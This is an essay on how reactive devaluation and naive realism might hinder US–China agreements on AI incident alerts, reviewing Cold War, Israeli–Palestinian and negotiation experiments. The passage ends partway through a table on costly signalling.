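# Reactive Devaluation and Naive Realism as Obstacles to US–China Agreements on AI Safety

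## The two biases and the US–China talks on AI

The United States and China have held talks about the risks of artificial intelligence on and off since May 2024. One of the more modest ideas raised is that each government should promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an arrangement of this kind to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that, a day later, Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

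Suppose that Chinese officials had drafted the same page, word for word, and handed it to Bessent. Would readers in Washington have liked it as much, and would readers in Beijing have preferred it to the American version? Psychologists who study conflict describe two biases that could affect the answers. Reactive devaluation is rating an offer lower than its terms warrant because a rival made it. Naive realism is the belief that one sees matters as they are, so anyone who disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased. (Philosophers use the same name for a theory of sense perception.) If either bias is strong among the people who handle these talks, the two governments could turn down agreements that would make both safer.

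### Origin of the two terms

Lee Ross, a social psychologist at Stanford University, and his colleague Constance Stillinger proposed the idea of reactive devaluation in a 1988 paper on psychological barriers to resolving conflicts. Ross later devoted a chapter to it, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). The researchers wanted to explain why parties so often miss deals that both would prefer to the status quo. Bland and Ross recall in *Relational Barriers* (2008) that the Cold War arms race was much on the researchers' minds.

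Bland and Ross describe structural, strategic and psychological barriers to agreement. A structural barrier might be a bureaucracy that discourages political risk, or a process that requires one side to concede first without being sure the other will follow. Strategic barriers come from hard bargaining, in which negotiators bluff, keep secrets and stall to get a larger share. Psychological barriers come from how people perceive and interpret events, and reactive devaluation is one of them. Structural and strategic barriers can also make a negotiation over AI fail, so a failure alone is weak evidence of bias.

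Their definition of reactive devaluation is somewhat broader than the one above. They write that people devalue a concession once it is actually offered, especially by an adversary. A Chinese official who had wanted incident warnings might decide, once the Americans offered them, that access to advanced chips mattered more, a subject the Manhattan discussion did not cover. The same could happen with an offer from a friendly country. But an offer loses further appeal when it comes from a rival, and that further loss matters most between Washington and Beijing.

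In 1949 Gustav Ichheiser described how people explain disagreement by some defect in the other person. The psychologist Solomon Asch used the phrase "naive realism" in a 1952 textbook for the everyday attitude that things are as they appear. In the 1990s Ross and several colleagues, notably Andrew Ward, turned the idea into an account of conflict. In Ross and Ward's version, a person believes that she sees the world objectively and expects other reasonable people to agree with her once they have the same information. When they still disagree, she concludes that they lack the facts, cannot reason from them, or are biased. Bland and Ross add that she also expects a neutral outsider to take her side and sees the outsider's failure to do so as hostility, which makes mediation harder.

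This causes trouble when the two sides differ in construal, the meaning a reader gives to a vague term in a proposal. Construal can change with the proposal's author. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995), Robinson, Keltner and colleagues describe two seemingly opposite errors. People may fail to notice that their opponents are, in effect, responding to a different object. Or they may notice the difference and exaggerate it, because they attribute their own reading to the evidence and their opponents' reading to ideology or self-interest.

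The incident proposal is vague enough to allow both errors. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the threshold for an alert was still unclear, and that public statements did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. The two governments also use different names for the incidents. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American government refers to "SI incidents", after President Donald Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents". A reader who trusts the proposal's author might take a serious incident to mean that a developer has lost control of a model, while one who distrusts the author might suspect that the term covers any security flaw the rival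 would like to hear about.

### How naive realism can produce reactive devaluation

Ross saw the two tendencies as connected. The Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, a report on one of his lectures, presents reactive devaluation as the most impenetrable of the barriers that naive realism creates. A simple example of the connection would be an American official reading a Chinese draft on incident warnings.

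A US negotiator reading a Chinese draft may take her own estimate of what AI safety requires for a plain description of the situation. The Chinese drafters have roughly the same facts but wrote a different draft from the one she would have written, so she concludes that the differences reflect their interests rather than a better reading of the facts. She then treats their support for the draft as evidence of whom it benefits, but not of whether it is good. If she also holds a fixed-pie belief, the assumption that whatever benefits the other side must harm her own, she may rate the draft lower than its terms justify without having found a clause she objects to.

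A Chinese official could reason the same way about an American draft. But if the American official accepts that the Chinese drafters may understand some risk better than she does, their support for the text becomes a point in its favour. If she thinks that an AI accident would hurt both countries, she has no reason to count China's gain as her loss.

Reactive devaluation can also occur without naive realism. Loss aversion (people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size) could make a swap of equal concessions look like a poor trade to both parties, even if neither thinks the other is biased. *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024) proposes another source of misunderstanding that would work alongside naive realism. Participants in that study assumed they had enough information to decide even when they lacked half of what was relevant. People who think they already know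 enough see little need for perspective-taking, the deliberate effort to consider a situation from the other side's point of view. The effect may be smaller for officials, who have analysts and intelligence services to fill in the gaps.

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own defence look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. The United States and China could get stuck in one over AI without any psychological error, since neither government can be sure what the other would do with a lead. Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had warned in May that when both countries try to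 make themselves safe by getting ahead in the technology, both may end up less secure, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Naive realism would make the dilemma worse, because a government that regards its own lead as obviously defensive will find it hard to explain the other's alarm except as hostility or propaganda.

### Source effects and bias

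A source effect is the difference in how people rate the same proposal when researchers credit it to different authors, whatever the cause. Researchers can measure it fairly simply by giving two groups the same text and changing only the author's name. Ross and his colleagues did this with arms-control and peace proposals and found sizeable gaps. Anyone who calls such a gap reactive devaluation also claims that the terms and the author's record do not justify the lower rating.

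Sometimes they do justify it. Whoever wrote the text chose its wording and may know where the loopholes are. Take some invented numbers. An American official values the warning scheme at +10 if both countries report honestly, and at −5 if China collects American reports and withholds its own. When her own colleagues wrote the draft, she puts the chance of honest reporting at 80%, and the scheme is worth

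0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

A Chinese draft might contain an exemption that she has missed, so she lowers the chance to 60%:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

That is a source effect of 3 points, which involves no bias if 60% is a reasonable estimate. If she instead rates the Chinese draft at 2, the source effect is 5 points. Reasonable suspicion explains 3 of those points, and reactive devaluation explains the other 2.

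More generally, let *V* be the rating a reader actually gives and *W* the rating that the terms, together with sensible inferences from the authorship, would support. Then

source effect = *V*(own side) − *V*(rival)

reactive devaluation = *W*(rival) − *V*(rival).

Part of the source effect may also come from people overrating their own side's draft, which is why a version credited to a neutral author is useful in experiments.

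An experiment can measure the *V*s, but *W* has to be supported by argument. In the example, *W* depends on the 60% chance of honest reporting, which is a judgement about Chinese intentions. A colleague who put that chance at 75% would get a warranted value of 6.25 and see more than 4 points of bias in the same rating of 2. One who put it at 40% would get a warranted value of 1 and think the official slightly too generous. Showing that a source effect exists therefore doesn't settle whether distrust of a rival is sound. Construal adds a further complication, because if the named source changes what the official takes "serious incident" to mean, she may be giving a fair rating to a different agreement.

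### The talks so far

Formal talks on AI risk between the two governments have a short history, with a two-year gap in the middle.

- May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials meet to discuss the risks of AI.
- November 2024: President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
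- 20 September 2026, New York: AI comes up alongside trade, and Bessent proposes the incident alerts.
- 25–26 September 2026, Washington: after a summit between Trump and Xi, both governments announce the dialogue and an incident channel, an arrangement for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.
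- Mid-December 2026, Miami: the two leaders are due to meet at the G20 summit, for the fourth time in the year.

The Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it established, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured guardrails, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reported. Most of what the two governments have agreed is thus still general, and they have not yet written the clauses that might set off suspicion.

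### What might stand in the way

One view is that negotiators mark down an offer simply because they believe an adversary wrote it, as people in the experiments did. If so, negotiators would receive the Manhattan page better with no name on it. A mediator could come close to this by using a single negotiating text, a draft that the mediator holds and revises and that the parties criticise instead of exchanging offers.

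The opposing view is that the distrust is justified and that the obstacle is the two countries' interests. They compete over the technology they are discussing, and each has reasons to hide its weaknesses. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials have defended the talks as giving Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads that has good reason to be careful about what goes into an incident report. Taking the author's name off a draft proposal wouldn't help him much, because he would still want to know who wrote it and how either side could check what the other reports.

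These two views disagree partly about the size of each effect, since reasonable suspicion and reactive devaluation can both lower the same official's rating, as in the worked example. Naive realism suggests instead that the trouble starts before anyone makes an offer. On this account, each government mistakes its own export controls or model rules for neutral prudence and sees the other's as moves in a contest. Both could then sign an anonymous text while each expected the other to do most of the changing. Perspective-taking might help, as might Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts or former officials of the two states). Bland and Ross, who took part in such talks over other conflicts, warn that participants tend to arrive expecting the other side to do the learning.

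## The view that an offer loses value because a rival made it

The best-known evidence for reactive devaluation comes from a survey of American pedestrians that Constance Stillinger and her co-authors carried out in the last years of the Cold War. They described a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once and keep cutting until, about fifteen years later, neither had any nuclear weapons left. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed this plan, but it had attracted little attention in the United States, and the researchers counted only the answers of people who said it was new to them.

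The researchers varied whom they named as the plan's author. Among people who heard that President Ronald Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought that it favoured the United States or treated both countries evenly. The figure was 80% among those who heard that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% among those who heard that it came from Gorbachev.

The source effect between the two leaders is therefore 46 percentage points, with 10 points separating Reagan from the analysts and 36 separating the analysts from Gorbachev. People seem to have marked the rival down much more than they marked their own president up. Most of them probably pictured American analysts, though, so this isn't a perfectly neutral baseline. The 36-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 30 people had heard each version, its standard error would be about 12 points, whereas the 10-point gap could easily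 be noise in a sample of that size.

However, the survey measured only whom pedestrians thought the plan favoured. A person could think it favoured the Soviet Union and still prefer it to a continued arms race. The percentages also show only how many people chose "even-handed" or "favours them", not how far each person's opinion of the plan fell.

### Peace plans with the wrong name on them

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports a stricter test in Israel, which used a plan that one side had really written and questioned people on both sides of a live conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Some were told, correctly, that it was their own government's plan, and others were told that it was Palestinian. Those who believed it was Palestinian rated it lower.

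This result is harder to dismiss than the American one. Gorbachev really did write the disarmament plan, so suspicious pedestrians may have been right that he had shaped it to suit Moscow. In the Israeli study, the participants who marked the plan down were distrusting a text that their own negotiators had drafted in Israel's interest, with no Palestinian involvement. They couldn't have known this, so their suspicion was mistaken but not necessarily foolish.

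The second study instead used a plan that Palestinians had written, and had both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rate it. The researchers again varied which side they named as the author. Both groups devalued the plan to a similar degree when they thought it came from the other side. For the Arab participants, the other side was the Israeli government, so they rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it was Israeli. This suggests that the effect is not limited to the stronger or the weaker party in a conflict.

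Maoz and colleagues also compared Jewish "hawks", who favour a hard line in the conflict, with "doves", who favour compromise. Among participants told that a proposal came from a dovish Israeli government, Arabs and Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks believed the offer came from their own country's government, so nationality can't explain their reaction. They seem to have distrusted a government whose politics they disliked.

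If the same thing happens in Washington, a draft on AI incidents could lose support there even if nobody attributes it to China. A senator who thinks the administration is soft on Beijing might see the administration's own text as a gain for China. A Chinese official from a ministry that opposes the talks could treat a colleague's draft similarly, although a study of Israeli voters is weak evidence about bureaucrats in Beijing.

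Political camp may also stand in for something more basic, such as how people feel about the other side. *Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses* (Kahn, Liberman and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies that measured hatred and anger, compassion and empathy, and guilt and shame among Jewish-Israeli students. The students then responded to a general plan for ending the conflict and to narrower proposals for cooperation. Those with more hatred and less compassion or guilt generally responded worse to the plans. They also saw the plans' supporters as less wise and less patriotic, which is how naive realism would lead them to explain disagreement. Most of these associations held after controlling for political identity. For one proposal, Kahn and colleagues also examined how the students' feelings interacted with its supposed authorship, since an average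 source effect could hide a large drop in support among angry readers and almost none among the rest.

### What happens once a plan is on the table

In all the experiments on authorship, participants learned the author's name and the terms together. These experiments show that the name matters, but not that people come to like an idea less because a rival has offered it. Ross and his colleagues made that broader claim and tested it using a dispute on their own campus.

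In the 1980s, many Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa, then under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises to students. Under a "specific divestment" plan, the university would immediately sell its holdings in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under a "deadline" plan, it would wait two years, then sell all its shares in companies doing business in South Africa if the country had not made enough progress in dismantling apartheid. One group read that the university was about to adopt specific divestment, another that it was about to adopt the deadline plan, and a comparison group that it was considering both. All three groups then judged which plan was the bigger concession.

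Respondents tended to see whichever plan the university was supposedly about to adopt as the smaller concession. Ross reported that 85% picked specific divestment as the larger concession when the university was supposedly about to adopt the deadline. Only 40% did when it was supposedly about to adopt specific divestment, against 69% in the comparison group.

The students faced the same university and the same two plans in every version, so neither general dislike of the university nor the merits of the plans can explain why the plans' ranking reversed. Because the groups were otherwise alike, the comparison group shows roughly how the others would have answered without an imminent offer. The gap between 85% and 40% also implies that, leaving sampling error aside, at least 45 in every 100 students would have changed their ranking depending on which plan was about to be offered.

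The researchers also studied a real announcement. They asked students to evaluate several possible plans, including the one the university eventually chose, before the university published its decision and again afterwards. Students valued the chosen plan more highly while it was still hypothetical. This is closer to what a government would see if it floated an idea, got an encouraging response and then made a formal offer. It is weaker as an experiment because campus opinion could have changed for other reasons between the two surveys, a problem that the version with random groups avoids.

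The students' answers about which plan was the bigger concession may partly reflect how much they thought the university would give up under each plan, not only how much they liked it. A student might reason that administrators would offer whichever plan they minded less, and so conclude that the offered plan was the smaller concession while liking it as much as ever. The before-and-after evaluations make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because students there rated the plans themselves.

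None of these people had to negotiate. In *Dynamic Valuation*, Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) had pairs of participants exchange proposals face to face on the terms of a student loan, with one playing a student and the other a university financial aid officer. The researchers tracked how much each participant liked the proposals as the negotiation went on.

The loan officers devalued proposals after receiving them from the students, as the theory predicts, but the students did not devalue the officers' proposals. Both roles carried the same incentive to be suspicious of an opponent, so something else about the roles must matter. Perhaps an officer who controls the money hears a student's proposal as a demand, while a student who needs the loan hears the officer's proposal as a chance to get it. If so, a government that thinks it is ahead in AI might devalue offers more than one that thinks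 it is behind, though a single experiment with two invented roles is weak evidence for this.

Participants also came to like the proposals they offered and the ones they accepted. Curhan and colleagues connect this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes don't match, which they can reduce by deciding that what they did was right. Liking one's own offers can push two negotiators further apart even if neither devalues the other's. Suppose that both start by rating two drafts at 5 out of 10. After each has formally proposed one of them, each rates her own draft at 7 and the other's still at 5. Each now shows a two-point source effect, which an observer could easily mistake for hostility. The liking for accepted proposals could help negotiators, since it suggests that an agreement may look better to them after they sign it than before.

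The loan experiment also linked these changes to whether people reached a deal, which suggests that the bias can affect agreements as well as ratings. Having participants rate the proposals in advance, or hold a brief discussion before the first offers, altered both the shifts in liking and the rate of agreement.

### News of the rival's answer

People's opinion of their own side's offer can also depend on how the rival responds. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Maoz (2006) had Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession Israel had proposed to the Palestinians, who had rejected it in one version and accepted it in the other. Readers viewed the concession more favorably when the Palestinians had rejected it.

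Here the rival did not help write the proposal, so readers had no reason to fear a hidden clause. They learned only whether the other side wanted the deal. This result is unwelcome for negotiators, because winning the other side's agreement can reduce support at home. The American proposal for incident alerts went from Bessent's suggestion to a joint announcement in under a week, and some Americans may have liked it less because Beijing agreed so readily.

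The news affected doves but not hawks, even though hawks had reacted to the dovish government's name in the earlier work. Perhaps hawks disliked any concession to the Palestinians so much that no news could lower their opinion further, while doves were open to the concession and so could change their minds. If so, a rival's acceptance puts off the moderates on whom an agreement depends.

Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, ran a larger experiment on a similar question and got a different answer. In spring 2006, a survey firm telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a two-state plan that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations negotiated in 2003. Interviewers asked each person to imagine that recent polls showed majority Israeli support for the accords, showed majority opposition, or gave no information about Israeli opinion.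 The same three possibilities applied to Palestinian opinion, which made nine combinations with 42 to 50 people in each. Participants then said whether they would vote for an agreement based on the accords.

| | Most Palestinians support | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most Israelis support** | 59.2% | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| **No information on Israelis** | 49.0% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
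| **Most Israelis oppose** | 36.0% | 29.8% | 52.1% |

If Israelis held a fixed-pie belief, Palestinian support should have made them less likely to vote for the accords. Across the three rows, 48% would vote for the accords when most Palestinians supported them and 52% when most Palestinians opposed them, a difference that chance can easily explain. Palestinian opinion also had no detectable effect on whether participants thought the accords were good for Israel. The opinion of other Israelis had a clear effect on the vote. When most other Israelis supported the accords, 57% would vote for them, compared with 39% when most opposed them.

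Malhotra and Ginges argue that participants cared about whether the two sides would carry out the agreement. A deal that only one side likes may fall apart, so people should prefer one that both sides like, or even one that both dislike. The figures fit this moderately well. When polls showed that the two peoples both liked or both disliked the accords, 55% of participants said they would vote for them, compared with 46% when the polls differed (p < 0.07, a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance). Participants also thought matched agreements were more likely to succeed, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference in votes.

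The bottom row shows what looks like devaluation. When most Israelis opposed the accords, the vote for them was 36% if most Palestinians supported them and 52% if most Palestinians opposed them. This 16-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so it may be due to chance, and the top row shows a slight difference in the opposite direction.

This is the best evidence in the group against a simple version of the theory, but it isn't strong enough to refute it. The imagined polls barely changed what participants believed. On a seven-point scale measuring belief that most Palestinians supported the accords, participants averaged 3.5 after hearing that most did and 3.0 after hearing that most didn't. The overall difference between 48% and 52% is compatible with a true drop of up to about 15 points. Malhotra and Ginges also varied the rival's support for a jointly negotiated plan, not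 the name of its author.

The two Israeli results might both be right. If a rival is pleased with a concession, that may suggest the side making it gave up too much. A complete agreement needs the rival's cooperation for years, so the rival's support makes it more likely to last. An incident channel for AI is much more like a complete agreement, because it is worthless to Washington if Beijing doesn't intend to use it.

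### Why the rating might fall

Researchers have suggested at least four mechanisms, and they make different predictions about what would help.

**Inference about the author.** A reader who knows little about the terms can learn something from who wants them. Malhotra and Ginges quote the American congressman Floyd Spence on the arms-control talks of the Cold War. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept only a treaty that was in their interests, and that "it cannot be in our best interest" if so. The step he took can be written down. Let *x* be what a deal is worth to one's own country and *y* what it is worth to the rival. If a reader learns *y*, her best straight-line estimate of *x* is

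expected *x* = average *x* + *ρ* × (*σx* / *σy*) × (*y* − average *y*)

where *σx* and *σy* measure how widely the two values vary from deal to deal, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Suppose that the averages are zero, the spreads are equal, and the rival would only propose something worth 10 to itself. Spence's fixed-pie belief sets *ρ* at −1, so he expects the deal to cost his country 10. A reader who sees no connection between the two countries' gains sets *ρ* at 0 and learns nothing from the rival's enthusiasm. One who thinks that both countries mostly gain or lose together might set it at 0.5, and would then expect to gain 5.

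So the inference is legitimate, and any mistake is in the value of *ρ*. The Reagan–Gorbachev survey fits this mechanism well, since pedestrians could not judge a disarmament plan in detail and its author was the most informative thing they knew about it. The Israeli news experiment also fits, because acceptance shows that *y* is high. The telephone survey is evidence against the idea that people routinely use a *ρ* near −1.

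**Changed construal.** Readers may rate a rival's plan lower because the author's name changes what they take its terms to mean, as it could with "serious incident". Maoz and colleagues' third study examined the role of such differences in interpretation in the devaluation.

Such a test needs to show that the name attached to a plan changes how people interpret it, and that their interpretation then changes how they rate it. The second link is hard to establish because people who already dislike a plan may interpret it pessimistically to justify their dislike. Statistics alone can't show which came first when researchers collect interpretations and ratings from the same people at about the same time. Kahn and colleagues discuss the relevance of this type of analysis. Construal is also unlikely to be the only cause of devaluation, since Malhotra and Ginges cite the same 2002 experiments as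 evidence that people devalue offers even when the terms contain little or no ambiguity.

**Loss aversion.** If people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, giving up something worth 10 to receive something worth 10 feels like a net loss of 10. None of the experiments isolates this effect, and it doesn't easily explain the main finding. The pedestrians read about identical cuts under each name, so aversion to losing American missiles should have lowered Reagan's figure as much as Gorbachev's. Who proposes a cut could still matter indirectly, if the same cut feels like a loss when Moscow demands it and a generous gesture when Washington volunteers it.

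In the divestment dispute, the effect of loss aversion could depend on what students hoped for. A student who is counting on full divestment may see any real settlement as a loss compared with that goal, whereas a hypothetical plan doesn't yet take anything away from her. But people tend to be attached to what they already have. If students had treated the imminent plan as theirs, loss aversion should have made them value it more.

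The psychological theory of reactance holds that people want an option more when someone takes it away from them. Offering one plan makes the other unavailable, which could make the other more attractive. The Stanford students and the loan officers followed this pattern, but the participants who played students did not. The theory is also supported by an unpublished 1994 study by Lepper, Ross, Tsai and Ward, which, according to Malhotra and Ginges, found that people devalue offers even from someone they don't regard as an opponent. Spence's logic applies less strongly to such offers, though people may still assume that anyone making an offer, friend or not, picks the option that requires giving up the least.

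The mechanisms matter in practice because they call for different remedies. Leaving the author's name off a draft should reduce inference and changed construal, provided readers can't guess who wrote it. It would not reduce reactance, because an anonymous offer still excludes other options. A precise definition of "serious incident" would reduce construal problems but would not address Spence's reasoning.

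### How far the evidence can be trusted

The most famous results are the least well documented. Stillinger, Epelbaum, Keltner and Ross described the early experiments in a manuscript that was under review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* around the start of the 1990s but seems never to have appeared there. Most readers know the figures from summaries, chiefly Ross's chapter and an earlier article he wrote with Stillinger. Such summaries give percentages but not the raw data, and other researchers can't check how the team chose its measures or whether it ran other versions that didn't show the effect.

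Nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of the main experiments, in which researchers commit to a method and analysis before collecting data. There doesn't seem to be a meta-analysis either, which would pool the studies to estimate an average effect. This gap is serious because the finding comes from 1980s social psychology, and many well-known effects from that period shrank or vanished when other teams repeated the experiments. Kahn and colleagues listed replicability and robustness among the issues their results raised.

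The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Ross co-wrote the American experiments, the 2002 Israeli ones, the loan negotiation and the work on hatred and compassion, and Maoz, who ran the news experiment, had been his co-author. This is normal for a research programme, but one group's habit or blind spot could affect most of the evidence. Two teams that did not include Ross give less support: Malhotra and Ginges, and Korobkin and Guthrie. *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement* (Korobkin and Guthrie, 1994) examined why people in lawsuits turn down offers to settle. It concluded that considerations other than maximising value can affect the decision, but that conclusion rests on experiments about framing and a desire for equity as well as reactive devaluation.

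Korobkin and Guthrie's nine experiments also give an idea of the usual scale, with nearly 450 people in total, or about 50 in each. An experiment that divides 50 people into two groups will reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations. When a small experiment does find a statistically significant effect, its estimate tends to be too large. If journals and authors favour significant results, the literature ends up with too many large effects. The Reagan–Gorbachev gap might be an example, and a repeat could well find that Americans mark down a rival's plan by 15 points instead of 36.

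The experiments also sampled a narrow range of people, namely American pedestrians and students, and Israelis judging one exceptionally bitter conflict. None recruited people in China. It is also unclear whether officials who read drafts for a living behave like respondents who have a few minutes and no staff to advise them.

Still, the case for some source effect is reasonably good. Researchers found it in two countries, with real and invented authorship, on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and with several study designs, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it. The case for a large effect is much weaker, and the case for a bias of any particular size is weaker still, since some of the drop in an offer's value may be warranted.

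A replication suited to the AI talks wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could show American and Chinese participants the same one-page incident agreement, attributed to Washington, Beijing or a neutral body, and ask what they think "serious incident" means and how likely the rival is to report honestly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50% to 40%, they would need about 390 people per version in each country, or some 2,300 in total. This sample would be ordinary for an online survey but many times larger than that of the typical experiment behind the theory.

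## The view that distrust is sound and interests are the obstacle

Governments mostly put forward proposals that suit them. An American official who knows only that a draft is Chinese therefore also knows that somebody in Beijing thought it good for China. She can reasonably think less of it for that reason, without sharing Congressman Spence's belief that whatever helps a rival must hurt the United States. How much it should lower her opinion depends on the subject of the draft.

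### What a rival's name is worth as evidence

Suppose that, of all the agreements the two countries could make on some subject, 50% would be good for both, 20% good only for the United States and 30% good only for China. A drafter who is indifferent to both countries picks from the whole pool, so 70% of that drafter's offers will be good for the United States. A Chinese drafter who offers only what suits China picks from the 50% and the 30%. The chance that this second draft is good for the United States is

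0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%.

The official should trust the Chinese draft a little less than the neutral one, but the Chinese draft is still more likely than not to help her country.

On a more contested subject, perhaps only 10% of possible agreements would be good for both countries, with 45% good only for the United States and 45% good only for China. The neutral drafter's figure is then 55%, and the Chinese drafter's is 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18%. The official reasons the same way as before, but the discount has grown from 7.5 points to 37.

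| Good for both | Good only for one's own side | Good only for the rival | Good for neither | Chance a neutral draft is good for one's own side | Chance a rival's draft is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 18% |
| 16% | 64% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 44% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 80% |

The third row reproduces the fall from 80% to 44% in the Reagan–Gorbachev survey, so unbiased pedestrians could in principle have given those answers. But they would have had to hold the odd belief that 64% of conceivable disarmament plans would help only the United States and 20% only the Soviet Union. Someone who thought one-sided plans were equally likely to favour either country, and who gave the analysts' plan an 80% chance of helping the United States, should have lowered her estimate only to 75% on hearing that Gorbachev had proposed it.

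Reading the survey this way also confuses shares of respondents with probabilities. Suppose that pedestrians answer favourably whenever they see a better than 50% chance that the plan suits their country, and that 36% of pedestrians start out between 50% and 60%. If Gorbachev's name lowers everyone's estimate by ten percentage points, the share of favourable answers drops from 80% to 44%. A modest inference or a modest bias could therefore produce the large drop.

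In the last row of the table, a rival's authorship is a reason to think better of a proposal. A drafter who picks at random from that pool often produces a text that is useless to everyone, whereas a Chinese drafter looking for benefits to China rejects most of those useless texts. This holds only for subjects on which the two countries mostly gain or lose together. Incident warnings might be one, since many conceivable schemes would be too slow or too vague to help either country.

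Officials can also read the draft. Suppose that American analysts catch two-thirds of the texts that are good only for China and let everything else through. In the first row, a Chinese draft that passes this check has an 83% chance of being good for the United States, compared with 87.5% for a neutral draft that passes, so the gap has nearly halved. In the second row, the check raises the two figures to 40% and 79%, but the gap stays about as wide. Checking drafts well therefore makes the author's name less informative on subjects where the countries have a lot in common, but not necessarily on others.

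### When a discount becomes a bias

Malhotra and Ginges call the fixed-pie belief a bias when it persists where both sides could gain. Two kinds of evidence would help show that someone has moved from reasonable inference to bias.

One piece of evidence against this view would be a discount that persists when people already know what the terms are worth. An experimenter could give participants a table of guaranteed payoffs and vary only the name of the proposer. If the rival's name still lowered their ratings, the participants couldn't be reacting to a suspected hidden clause. The existing studies haven't tested this. In the 2002 Israeli experiments, participants read a detailed description of a peace plan, but they still couldn't know whether the other side would carry it out, and much of the plan's value depends on that.

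A discount can also be larger than the rival's record supports. If 12 of a rival's last 20 offers turned out well for one's own country, giving the next similar offer a 30% chance of doing so is probably unfair. An estimate of 45% may be fair, since a rate based on 20 offers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Such a record is also hard to assemble, because nobody learns how a rejected offer would have worked out. There is almost no record on AI, so officials have to rely on records from trade or arms control, and someone who already dislikes China can pick the field in which China behaved worst.

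Considering a rival's opinion can also be sensible because it helps predict whether an agreement will last, as the telephone survey on the Geneva Accords suggested. Respondents rated how likely the accords were to succeed in practice on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.6 when polls showed that both Israelis and Palestinians supported the accords, 3.2 when both opposed them, and 2.5 when most Palestinians supported them and most Israelis did not.

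This evidence has limits. Malhotra and Ginges counted people who heard nothing about either side's opinion as having heard of a balanced agreement. Among people told both sides' opinions, 56% would vote for the accords when the two peoples agreed and 45% when they disagreed, a gap of 11 points with a standard error of about 7. Beliefs about whether the accords were good for Israel also predicted votes far more strongly than beliefs about whether they would work. Still, hawks and doves responded to balance in much the same way, so people who already liked compromise weren't the only ones who cared about balance.

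Malhotra and Ginges draw advice from this that runs against the usual reading of reactive devaluation. If a deal's benefits to one's own side are clear, a negotiator may do well to point out that the other side is satisfied too. If the American public already saw what the United States would get from an AI agreement, an American negotiator would have reason to publicise Chinese approval instead of hiding it.

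### Why costly gestures may not persuade

If distrust rests on inference, a sincere government should be able to reduce it by accepting a loss that an insincere one would not accept. Political scientists call this a costly signal. Kai Quek tested the idea in three experiments, published in 2016, which the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK* summarises. Some participants could pay a cost they could not recover to show they were serious about a threat, and others decided whether to give in.

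As the theory predicts, senders to whom Quek had randomly given a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay. The senders expected their payment to influence the receivers, but Quek (2020) recalls in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that the receivers were equally likely to give in whether or not the sender had paid.

A government that delayed a powerful model to show that it took safety seriously could be disappointed in the same way. The receivers in the games failed to draw an inference that they should have drawn according to the theory. This was not reactive devaluation, because the games did not involve real rival countries. So people can be too trusting or too suspicious for reasons that have nothing to do with who the other party is.

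In later experiments, Quek tested which costs persuade people. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek varied the type of cost attached to the threat and the size of that cost, from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). Participants rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
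|---|---|---|---|
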